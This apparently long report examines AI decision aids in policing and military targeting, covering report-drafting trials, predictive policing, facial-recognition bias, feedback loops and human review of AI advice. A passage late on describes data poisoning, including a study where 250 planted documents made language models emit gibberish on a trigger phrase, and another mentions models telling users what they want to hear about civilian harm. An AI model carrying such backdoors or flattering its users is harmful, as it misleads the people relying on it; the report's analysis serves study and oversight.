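The estimate for redaction has a clearer basis. Before police send a video to prosecutors, they must remove private details such as the faces of bystanders. The Home Office and a technology unit compared the time several forces took to do this with the time the same footage took using better software and a better procedure, and found savings of up to 60 per cent. If every force made these savings, they would total 11,000 officer days a month, which the Home Office also presents as a million hours a year and as 550 officers. Because both the software and the procedure changed, the comparison doesn't show how much time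 the software saved by itself.

The Home Office's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* describes a kidnapping case in which software reviewed 800 hours of footage in three hours and the suspect pleaded guilty early. Detectives might not have watched all 800 hours themselves, since they usually start with the likely times and places. The example also doesn't include a count of what the software missed. It is good evidence that the tool can help in a large case, but we can't reliably estimate from it how much time the tool would save in an ordinary one.

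Chief constables decide how to use any time the tools save. In November 2026 Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an investigation into whether police technology delivers its intended benefits (*New inquiry*, 2026).

### Trials of report-writing software

The best test so far of a claimed time saving is of Draft One, which the American company Axon sells alongside its body cameras. Draft One transcribes the camera's audio and has a language model write a report from the transcript. The officer first enters basic facts, such as the type of crime and whether there was an arrest, then corrects the draft and confirms that it is accurate. Axon publicised one police department's claim that officers spent 82 per cent less time on reports. According to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, that figure came from officers' own estimates.

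In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested the claim in Manchester, New Hampshire, a city of about 115,000 people. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual, and the trial covered 755 reports. They chose their method of analysis before collecting the data, so they could not try several and keep the one that gave the most interesting result. The records system logged when officers opened and submitted each report, so the researchers did not have to estimate how long the work took.

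Draft One made no statistically significant difference to the time officers took to write reports. In the main analysis, its users took about 30 minutes less per report, but the margin of error ran from roughly 107 minutes less to 48 minutes more. A few reports stayed open for a very long time, perhaps because officers left them unfinished and came back later, and these dominated the average. The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting writing times to vary much less, so the main result is only weak evidence that Draft One saves no time.

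Their other analyses are more informative. When they used a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of extreme cases, the estimated saving was about 2 per cent, with a margin of error from roughly a 20 per cent saving to a 20 per cent increase. When they dropped the longest 5 per cent of reports, Draft One users took about three minutes longer than the others, who averaged 47 minutes. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant effect. These results are consistent with a small saving in Manchester but rule out one near 82 per cent.

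One likely reason is that writing the narrative is only part of completing a police report. Officers also enter details for each witness, suspect and piece of property, which Draft One did not fill in. Many officers already used templates for common incidents. The trial covered only one department, and a force with longer reports or slower typists might see a different result.

After the trial, Boehme, Adams and colleagues surveyed the same department for *Writing at the speed of hype* (2025). Forty-eight per cent of the officers who had used Draft One reported that it saved them time. Compared with the trial's results, this suggests that users' reports of time saved can be unreliable, which is a reason to find out how many of the projects behind the six million hours timed the work. Supervisors thought the reports were better and more complete, so Draft One may still save time at the review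 stage if sergeants send fewer reports back.

Later evidence also suggests that AI drafting tools do not save officers time. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial, partly because officers lost time reviewing the drafts, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department*. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) examined a different tool, which Hertfordshire Constabulary in England used to turn recorded video interviews with victims of domestic abuse into witness statements. Each incident took 18.5 minutes longer with the tool, according to a summary by Adams that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) quotes. The statements were also harder to read than those written by officers, and some contained invented details. But this was the tool's first version, and newer models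 may do better.

The evidence on quality is more mixed. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) describes a test by the developers of one drafting system, in which experts compared 113 pairs of reports without knowing which ones the software had helped to write. The assisted reports scored significantly higher on two of six ratings, including terminology, and about the same on the other four.

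The ACLU, which opposes the technology, describes a newer independent study that Adams co-wrote. In the study, 92 senior officers rated 80 reports, 20 of them written with Draft One's help. The officers could not tell which reports these were but rated them as less accurate, by enough to move an average report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. The study used five ratings, so one modestly significant result could be due to chance. The officers also judged how accurate the reports seemed rather than comparing them with the recordings.

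In early June 2026, two days before PoliceAI opened, International Business Times UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026) reported that forces in England and Wales had paused the use of AI for court statements. Thorne, in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, attributes the intervention to Alex Murray, who runs PoliceAI, and notes that officers lose some of the time AI saves if they have to check every important claim against the evidence.

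Checking AI-generated statements for invented facts is not enough either. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes *R v Gibson*, in which an officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of a victim's interview and asked for a statement that would "achieve the highest sentence". The officer also wanted the statement to make a judge weep. It drew on what the victim had said, so an officer looking only for false details might have approved it.

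### Why Chicago and Los Angeles gave up on prediction

An earlier wave of enthusiasm for software among American police ended badly. From 2013 Chicago's police used a Strategic Subject List, which scored people on how likely they were to shoot someone or be shot. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied the first version and found that people on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people who were not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Officers had received little guidance on how to help the people listed, and some seem to have treated them as suspects.

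Chicago stopped using the scores in late 2019, when the federal money for them ran out. In January 2020 the city's inspector general criticised their reliability, the training officers received and the use of arrests that had not led to convictions.

Los Angeles had two main programmes. PredPol marked squares about 150 metres on each side where it predicted crime. Operation LASER, which used Palantir's software, kept a list of supposed chronic offenders and gave people points for things such as gang membership, past violence and contacts with the police. An officer could therefore raise a person's score by stopping them. In 2019 the inspector general of the city's police commission found that staff applied the criteria inconsistently and that nearly half of the people listed had at most one arrest for a violent crime. The police ended LASER that spring. They ended PredPol in 2020, citing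 the cost during the pandemic.

The company behind PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, closed in 2023. That year the news site The Markup checked 23,631 of the software's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and fewer than 100 matched a crime that the police later recorded. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors, took on Geolitica's engineers and has its own software for planning patrols.

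American police forces have since spent more on tools that find a particular person or car, such as number-plate readers, facial recognition, drones and control rooms that show many camera feeds together. These tools remove some of the guesswork, because a camera records a car that actually passed, but they collect data on far more people.

The British government plans to keep using crime prediction. In its white paper, it promises a crime map covering all of England and Wales, focused at first on knife crime, and proposes adding data from health and education services. RUSI also mentions a Ministry of Justice project on predicting murders, which officials have since renamed as work on sharing data to improve risk assessment.

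### Practice in other countries

The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, and most buy their own software. A company can sell to hundreds of departments before anyone tests its claims, and when one city drops a tool, its neighbours can keep using it. The American market therefore changes quickly and is hard to follow. Trials like the one in Manchester are also fairly easy to arrange, because only one department has to agree.

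Germany's states run most of its police forces. Some forces tried software that predicted burglaries, on the theory that burglars often return to the same area. Palantir's software, which lets officers search many police databases together, has caused a larger dispute. Hesse, North Rhine-Westphalia and Bavaria have used it, and Baden-Württemberg signed a contract in 2025. In 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the laws allowing such analysis in Hesse and Hamburg were unconstitutional. The court did not ban the software, but it required stricter conditions as police search more data with more complex methods. What German officers may do with the software therefore depends on how serious the threat is.

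Spain's best-known police decision aid is VioGén, a national system that the Interior Ministry introduced in 2007 to protect women from violent partners and former partners. When a woman reports abuse, an officer fills in a questionnaire on matters such as threats, weapons and earlier violence. A formula then produces a risk level, which determines how often the police contact her and what protection she gets. Officers may raise the level if they think it is too low. Chicago's list was also meant to protect potential victims, but VioGén links each result to a specific service, which is probably the main difference between them.

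An extreme case of police use is in Xinjiang, China, where a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and electricity meters. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the officers' app in 2019 and found that it sent them alerts about people to investigate. Lawful behaviour, such as using an unusual amount of electricity, could prompt an alert. In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to what the government called education and training, according to an internal bulletin published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. Here too, officials formally made the decisions, but people had little chance to challenge them.

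### When military suppliers sell to the police

A subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned military contractor, supplied the Xinjiang platform. In other countries, too, companies commonly supply both the armed forces and law enforcement. The American firm Skydio sells drones to the US Army and to police departments. Anduril, which makes weapons and battlefield software, also makes surveillance towers for the US border.

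Palantir, the company behind Maven, is the most important example. Its main customers were originally intelligence agencies. Police in Germany also use its software, and police in Los Angeles used to. In Britain, Palantir is helping to develop tools for sharing intelligence between forces and analysing data from phones, according to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026). The Metropolitan Police Federation, which represents ordinary officers in London, objected when the force used Palantir's products to monitor its staff.

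The US immigration agency, ICE, has used Palantir's software for more than a decade. In April 2025 it agreed to pay the company about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, which is meant to help the agency choose whom to deport and track each case. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported on another Palantir tool for ICE, ELITE, which shows possible targets for deportation on a map. It opens a file on each person and scores how likely an address is to be current. The score does not measure whether the agency has the right person or whether that person may lawfully stay.

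Maven and these civilian systems are technically similar in that they link records and move each case through a series of stages. Customers with the same supplier do not necessarily share data, and Palantir says each customer controls its own. The features can still be useful in a new setting. For instance, a log of who opened a record can help a police force catch an officer who looks up a former girlfriend.

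Military intelligence files mostly concern foreign forces and the people around them, while police records include many victims, witnesses and people who were never charged. Victims and witnesses gave their details to report a burglary or a beating, and a tool that searches all the records at once can turn those details into leads. If an immigration agency also gains access, some victims may stop calling the police.

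A military commander can act on secret intelligence and may never have to explain it in public, but a police officer may have to tell a defence lawyer where a piece of information came from, how old it is and who altered it (its *provenance*). Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs, made a similar point about AI-written reports in Police1's *AI can write the police report* (2026), saying that the officer, not the software, has to testify. He cited a case about immigration raids in Chicago, in which a federal judge questioned the credibility of agents after learning that at least one had used ChatGPT to prepare a report on the use of force. A police force that buys military software therefore needs to be able to trace each result back to its original records, even if the military customer never asked for that.

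## How data become a recommendation, and how errors enter

Data become a recommendation in about six steps. An organisation collects data, and people label examples of what the software should find. A model learns from those examples and gives each new case a score. Someone sets a threshold above which a score produces an alert, and a screen displays the result. Errors can enter at every step and are often hard for the officer or analyst at the screen to see.

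### From record to screen

No collection of data is complete. Draft One works from a body camera's sound, so its draft lacks whatever the officer saw but nobody mentioned. According to Defense One (2026), American military intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. If a building changes its use and nobody updates the entry, as at Minab, every later step can work as designed and still lead to the wrong building. Someone who knows the place could notice the error, but the commander sees an ordinary entry. MeriTalk's *Former NSA Director* (2026) reports that Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency, expects engineers to eliminate invented facts eventually but thinks bad source data will always be a problem.

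People then label examples with the right answer, such as "tank" or "not a tank". Tanks are fairly easy to label, but guilt and membership of an armed group are not. Police records show whom officers arrested, not who committed crimes, so a developer who uses arrests as labels trains the model to predict arrests. One of Abraham's sources in *'Lavender'* said that the people who trained the system used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers among the examples. A model trained that way would tend to flag more civil defence workers, and a test with the same labels would count those flags as correct. To find the mistake, someone would have to check the labelled examples.

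The model learns whichever features best separate the labelled groups, and innocent people may share them. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes software that the US Border Patrol uses to scan number-plate records and flag cars with "suspicious" driving patterns. It also mentions a woman who was on a road trip through several states in September 2025 when an officer who claimed to be from the FBI pulled her over and told her that her driving pattern had triggered a flag. Long, indirect routes may be typical of smugglers, but tourists often take them too. The officer may see only the flag, although an engineer with access to the model can test which features raise a score.

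A face-matching score of 0.64 measures how alike two pictures are on the software's own scale, but is easily misread as a 64 per cent chance that they show the same person. To find out how often matches with that score are correct, testers have to check many of them and count how many were right, which a user with one case on the screen can't do.

Whoever sets the threshold chooses how many missed cases to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms. Another of Abraham's sources said the number of people Lavender marked kept changing because it depended on where the army set the threshold. An officer who approves a name may not know what the threshold was that day.

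The display can hide all of this. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, imagine a tool that gives analysts a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. Many tools probably show less. Even a ranking like this doesn't show whether the top two targets were almost tied, and it leaves out anything below the threshold. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that the picture may be wrong "in ways the interface does not disclose".

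### Base rates and precision

*Precision*, the share of alerts that are correct, depends on three numbers. The *base rate* (b) is the share of people scanned who are wanted. The *detection rate* (d) is the share of wanted people the system flags. The *false-positive rate* (f) is the share of everyone else it flags.

precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The fraction divides the share of people who set off a correct alert by the share who set off any alert.

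Suppose a camera van scans 100,000 faces, of which 20 belong to wanted people. It detects 90 per cent of wanted people and has a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, meaning it wrongly flags one in a thousand people who aren't wanted. The van flags 18 of the 20 wanted people, but it also flags about 100 of the other 99,980. Despite the low false-positive rate, only 18 of roughly 118 alerts are correct, a precision of about 15 per cent.

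Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.01 per cent cuts the van's false alerts to about 10 and raises its precision to about 64 per cent. Precision would also rise to about 64 per cent if the software stayed the same but the crowd contained 200 wanted people instead of 20. A supplier therefore can't promise a certain precision without knowing what share of the people passing the camera will be wanted.

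London's Metropolitan Police do much better than either hypothetical van. In the year to September 2025, according to the force's annual report, its cameras scanned more than 3 million faces and produced about 2,000 alerts, ten of them false. Precision was therefore above 99 per cent, with roughly one false alert for every 300,000 faces. The figures don't show how many wanted people the cameras missed, because nobody stops a person who sets off no alert. A rare behaviour, such as smuggling, is harder for software to detect accurately, because a smuggler's driving pattern matches far more innocent people than a smuggler's face does.

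### Differences between groups

An average false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose the van's rate were 0.01 per cent for men and 0.1 per cent for women, and the same share of each group were wanted. Roughly 64 per cent of alerts about men would then be correct, compared with roughly 15 per cent of alerts about women.

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, found a racial gap in false matches from the facial recognition software that British police use to search the Police National Database. The Home Office published the results in December 2025. The laboratory searched for people who were not in the database, so any match was false. At a low threshold, the software returned a match for 0.04 per cent of white people, 4.0 per cent of Asian people and 5.5 per cent of Black people. The rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per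 cent for Black men.

A higher threshold reduces the bias but also the number of leads. In 2024 the council of police chiefs raised the threshold to reduce the bias, and the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained, and the council reversed the change a month later, according to documents reported by the *Guardian*. Some of the lost matches were presumably useful and others wrong, but the percentages don't show how many there were of each. The Home Office says independent testers found no statistically significant bias in the algorithm that will replace this one.

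Live facial recognition uses different software. When the laboratory tested the Metropolitan Police's system in 2023, it found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at the recommended threshold, but more false matches for Black people at lower ones. Even so, eight of the force's ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people. Ten cases are too few to measure a rate, and the result depends partly on where the force parked its vans, but the pattern is a good reason to keep counting false alerts by ethnic group.

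Gaps in accuracy between ethnic groups vary from one face recognition product to another. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many American algorithms produced more false matches for East Asian faces, while some Chinese ones did not. Training images probably explain part of the difference.

### Patrols and recorded crime

Another problem with crime records is that the police help to create them. A burglary usually enters the records when the victim calls, but a drug deal mostly enters them when an officer sees it. Sarah Brayne, who studied the Los Angeles police for *Big Data Surveillance* (2017), pointed out that crimes in public places are more likely to enter the data than crimes in private ones.

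Two hypothetical districts, Eastside and Westside, have the same amount of drug dealing, but past patrols recorded 60 offences in Eastside and 40 in Westside. If software divides the patrols 60 to 40, on average 60 per cent of the offences officers record will be in Eastside, and the records will keep showing a difference that doesn't exist. If the software instead sends every patrol to the district with more records, all newly recorded offences will be in Eastside, and the forecast will appear more accurate every week.

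In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. The police had recorded drug offences mainly in a few poorer, largely non-white areas. Using a national survey of drug use and a synthetic population, Lum and Isaac estimated that drug users lived across most of the city. The algorithm selected the same areas as the police records, and it would have exposed Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents. Lum and Isaac then simulated the effect of extra patrols, assuming that they would add 20 per cent to recorded crime in the grid squares that the algorithm picked. Its later forecasts concentrated even more heavily on those squares.

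Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), modelled predictive policing as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each of two districts. Someone draws a ball and sends a patrol to the matching district. If the officers find a crime, they add another ball of that colour to the urn. When one district has even slightly more crime than the other, its colour gradually fills the urn, until almost every patrol goes to that district. To correct this, the software can give less weight to crimes found in places where it was already likely to send a patrol. Including crimes reported by the public weakened the feedback loop in the model but did not remove it.

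PredPol replied that it did not forecast drug offences and relied on crimes that victims report, such as burglary and car theft. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), by Valasek and two of PredPol's founders, Brantingham and Mohler, analysed a randomised trial in Los Angeles. Officers patrolled with the software's maps on some days and with maps by human analysts on others. The ethnic mix of the people they arrested did not differ significantly between the two sets of days. This is good evidence that the software did not make arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did. However, the analysts may have had the same bias, and a feedback loop could take longer than the trial to develop.

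Relying on victims' reports doesn't entirely solve the problem either. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems* (2021), simulated patrol software for Bogotá, using survey data on how often victims in each district go to the police. The software overlooked hot spots in districts where victims seldom reported crimes.

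Most of the evidence for feedback loops comes from simulations, and nobody seems to have tracked one in a real police force over many years. A force could check for one by sending a few patrols to random places and comparing what they find with the forecast.

### Errors particular to language models

A language model produces likely text, which can be false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to how developers grade their models. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, more than "I don't know", so developers who aim for high scores end up with models that guess.

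Thorne, in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust too much*, recounts a case that CNN uncovered. In spring 2026, during the Iran war, an American special operations analyst asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship. The chatbot, which drew on public and classified material, wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when an official found the mistake. The second use of AI was probably as harmful as the first, because readers of a standard report have little reason to suspect that a chatbot supplied its main claim.

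AI tools can invent whole events, such as the football match that never took place but appeared in a British police report, or make small changes to real material. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time*, describe an error found in a test of Draft One on an old case. According to the draft, a person with a hidden gun had earlier threatened a woman's life, but in the recording the woman said there had been no threats. A reader who checks only whether the people and topics in the draft are real would miss this error.

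The way a user writes a question also affects the answer. Sclar, Choi and colleagues, in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), changed only details such as spacing and punctuation, and one model's accuracy moved by as much as 76 percentage points. Current models are probably much less sensitive to such changes, but a leading question can still distort an answer. An analyst who asks "What evidence shows that this house stores weapons?" will get a different selection from the files than one who asks what the house is used for. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a model may also tell its users what they want to hear, for example by playing down civilian harm that would complicate a mission. Researchers have seen this behavior in experiments, but those experiments don't show how often it happens in military tools.

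Andrew Moore, the first AI adviser to US Central Command, gave an example of a leading question in an interview published in November 2026. Someone suspects a house in a civilian area because a black pickup is parked nearby, and asks an AI system for supporting evidence. Within seconds the system might return 15,000 clues that seem to confirm the suspicion, but the house could still be the wrong one. This account comes from the Young Journalists Club's *CENTCOM's Warning* (2026), a Persian article from an Iranian state outlet that is openly hostile to the American military.

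The clues in this example can all be real and still fail to support the suspicion. Evidence supports a suspicion only if it is more likely to turn up when the suspicion is true than when it is false. If the same search would produce 15,000 clues about any house in the district, the clues are worthless as evidence about this one. Many of them may also repeat a single original report. The analyst can test for both problems by running the search on a house known to be ordinary, asking for evidence against the suspicion and tracing the clues to their sources.

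### New places and opponents

Developers usually hold back part of their data to test the model. These examples tend to come from the same cameras, places and months as the rest, so a good result shows only that the model works on similar data. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers in the XVIII Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time, while the Maven software managed about 60 per cent, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Maven has probably improved since, but GZERO World, which interviewed Manson about her later book on it, still lists failure in unfamiliar environments among the software's limits.

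CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, and the first kind carries over better to a new war. A shell follows the same physical laws in every country, but an enemy commander's next move depends on training, politics and mood, and there is little data from real wars to help predict it. Human Rights Watch adds that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. Similarly, a police patrol model built on data from a city where residents report most burglaries would misjudge a city where they report few.

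Opponents cause further errors by searching for cases that the software gets wrong. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to approach a camera system undetected. The system had spent several days learning to detect people by watching them walk around. Two of the Marines somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight. Criminals can also mislead a number-plate reader by copying the plate of an innocent driver's car. The software then reads the plate correctly, but the police pursue the wrong person.

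Opponents can also attack the data. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe false sensor readings that mislead a system during an operation, and *data poisoning*, in which someone plants misleading examples in the data a model learns from. In *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries*, Lawrence (2026) reports that General Randall Reed, who commands American military transport, has warned that planners could make "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence" after an enemy manipulates their algorithms.

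An attacker may need little material to poison a model's training data. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents could make language models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The models were smaller than the leading ones, and gibberish is easy to notice. A subtler attack might make a model misidentify one type of vehicle only when a particular mark was visible, and testers would miss the fault unless they happened to include that mark.

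## How much human review corrects

A person who reviews software's recommendations can correct a wrong one but can also overrule a right one, so review doesn't automatically improve decisions.

### The arithmetic of review

In the simplest case, the software answers yes or no and a reviewer either accepts the answer or overrides it. An *override* is any human decision that departs from the software's recommendation. The software is right with probability p. The reviewer overrides a share d of its errors and a share f of its correct answers.

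team accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)d

The first term covers the correct answers that the reviewer leaves alone, and the second covers the wrong answers that the reviewer reverses. Without a reviewer, the software has accuracy p, so review helps only if (1 − p)d is larger than pf.

| Software is right (p) | Reviewer catches errors (d) | Reviewer spoils correct answers (f) | Team is right |
|---|---|---|---|
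| 90% | 50% | 2% | 93.2% |
| 90% | 18% | 2% | 90.0% |
| 90% | 10% | 2% | 89.2% |
| 99% | 50% | 2% | 97.5% |

Software that is right 90 per cent of the time makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. If a reviewer corrects half of those errors but wrongly changes 18 of the 900 correct results, the final results contain 68 errors. If the reviewer corrects only a tenth of the errors and still wrongly changes 18 correct results, the total is 108, more than the software would make alone. With 18 wrong changes, the reviewer has to correct more than 18 per cent of the software's errors to improve on its results.

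The more accurate the software, the harder it is for a human reviewer to improve the results. Software that is 99 per cent accurate makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who wrongly overrides 2 per cent of the correct answers adds about 20 errors, so the results are worse overall even if the reviewer catches all 10 of the original errors.

However, accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad, which is rarely true in war or policing. If the software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are civilian, the weak reviewer in the third row spares 10 civilian targets and wrongly rejects 18 military ones. Accuracy falls, but the review is still worthwhile if a wrongful attack is more than 1.8 times as bad as a missed target, and most people would put the ratio far higher. The reviewer still lets 90 civilian targets through, so a person's approval offers very little reassurance.

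A police force or army seldom knows its own d and f, because it may never learn which of the recommendations it accepted were wrong. Researchers can measure both in an experiment, where they know the right answers.

### Following wrong advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how easily bad advice sways people. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and the participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot was only guessing, and it disagreed with participants half the time, whether or not they were right.

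In the first experiment, 135 participants changed their answer in 58.3 per cent of the cases in which the robot disagreed. In the second, 423 online participants did so in 67.3 per cent. First answers in the first experiment were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent when the robot disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. People nearly always kept their answer when the robot agreed, so overall accuracy in the first experiment was probably about 63 per cent, better than the robot's but worse than that of people's first answers. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their answer in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 per cent of those with a machine that showed its verdicts in a text box.

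These conditions made independent judgement very difficult. The symbol had disappeared, so participants had nothing to check, and they got no feedback that might have shown that the robot's advice was unreliable. They also thought the robot was better at the task than they were, so it was reasonable to defer to it. A real analyst can often look at another image or call a colleague. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble military procedure, and they call for tests with soldiers and police. The result is good evidence of what people do when they can't check the advice, but it doesn't show how often trained targeting officers defer to a machine.

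In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by their features, which gave people something to check advice against. They had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then saw advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random. People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice.

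After AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

Switching isn't always a mistake, because some of the advice was right. Most participants could also barely do the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five untimed practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so the survey is better evidence about whom people trust than about how well a competent reviewer catches errors.

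A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to work out the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. If we count only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjust for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested aid as for one still in testing, while the comparison group switched at nearly the same rate for both.

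This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training made the difference. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets were also far better at the task, getting 77 per cent right in practice compared with the public's 52 per cent. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but these adjustments are seldom perfect. The cadets were students with an average age of about 23, and nobody was pressing them to approve a strike. The test also could not measure what people miss when the software flags nothing.

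Advice can also shift judgements that have no correct answer. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. They then chose among five options in an imaginary war, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. The assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The robot and the human had almost the same influence. The assistant then recommended the opposite, and 28 of those 30 changed again.

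The study had no comparison group of cadets who answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers because they reconsidered on their own. But the results suggest that a commander's view of what counts as excessive civilian harm could depend partly on which recommendation came last.

### Rejecting good advice

Dutch police officers behaved differently from Holbrook's participants. For *Just like I thought* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 officers written scenarios about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape routes, and the officers chose which of two places to block. They trusted and followed the advice when it matched their professional intuition, and trusted it less when it did not.

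An officer like this doesn't approve everything the software suggests, but may not be checking it either. If officers always kept to their first view, the software would make them more confident but would not change their accuracy. Selten and colleagues see a benefit in this, because officers can correct faulty advice, and a drawback, because a fair system cannot correct a biased officer who ignores any advice that conflicts with their own view.

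The experiment collected 294 answers through an online survey. On a real shift, an officer who ignored the system might have to explain that to a supervisor, so the survey may overstate how freely officers depart from the system's advice.

Expertise probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Police officers know something about where offenders run, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol. The aircraft survey fits this explanation. People who got every practice round right switched after AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got every round wrong.

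Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure is probably misleading. The 702 members of the public had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so about 1,560 of those rounds should have included it. The analysis uses 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which a person had already given the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed, and therefore did not reject the advice.

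Wrongly rejecting a machine's output can still be disastrous. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, did not accept this.

### Teams compared with their better half

Results differ so much between tasks that it helps to pool many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 studies, mostly of AI that was not generative. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by a modest 0.23 standard deviations. Combining the two helped when the people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. The review model predicts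 this, since a reviewer of very accurate software has few errors to catch and many correct answers to wrongly change.

In October 2026 the same researchers published a similar analysis of generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), drawing on 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review. Human-AI teams outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two partners working alone. More capable AI has not closed that second gap, at least in published experiments.

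The second figure is less certain than the first because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone. AI agents also found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. Neither analysis estimates an effect for police officers or soldiers.

Both analyses show a weakness in how organisations usually test decision aids. A force that compares officers who have a tool with officers who don't will probably find an improvement. But unless it also tests the tool alone, it won't notice if its reviewers are making the results less accurate than the tool's own output.

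### Domestic violence scores in Spain

Spanish police have used VioGén's risk scores for almost two decades, whereas experiments last minutes or months. Officers can generally raise a score but not lower it, so their review is meant to catch only scores that are too low.

Adam Satariano and Roser Toll Pifarré reported in the *New York Times* in July 2024 that officers accepted VioGén's score about 95 per cent of the time. A careful reviewer would also accept most of a good system's scores, so this rate doesn't prove that the officers were careless. But their review could correct at most about five wrong scores in every hundred they reviewed.

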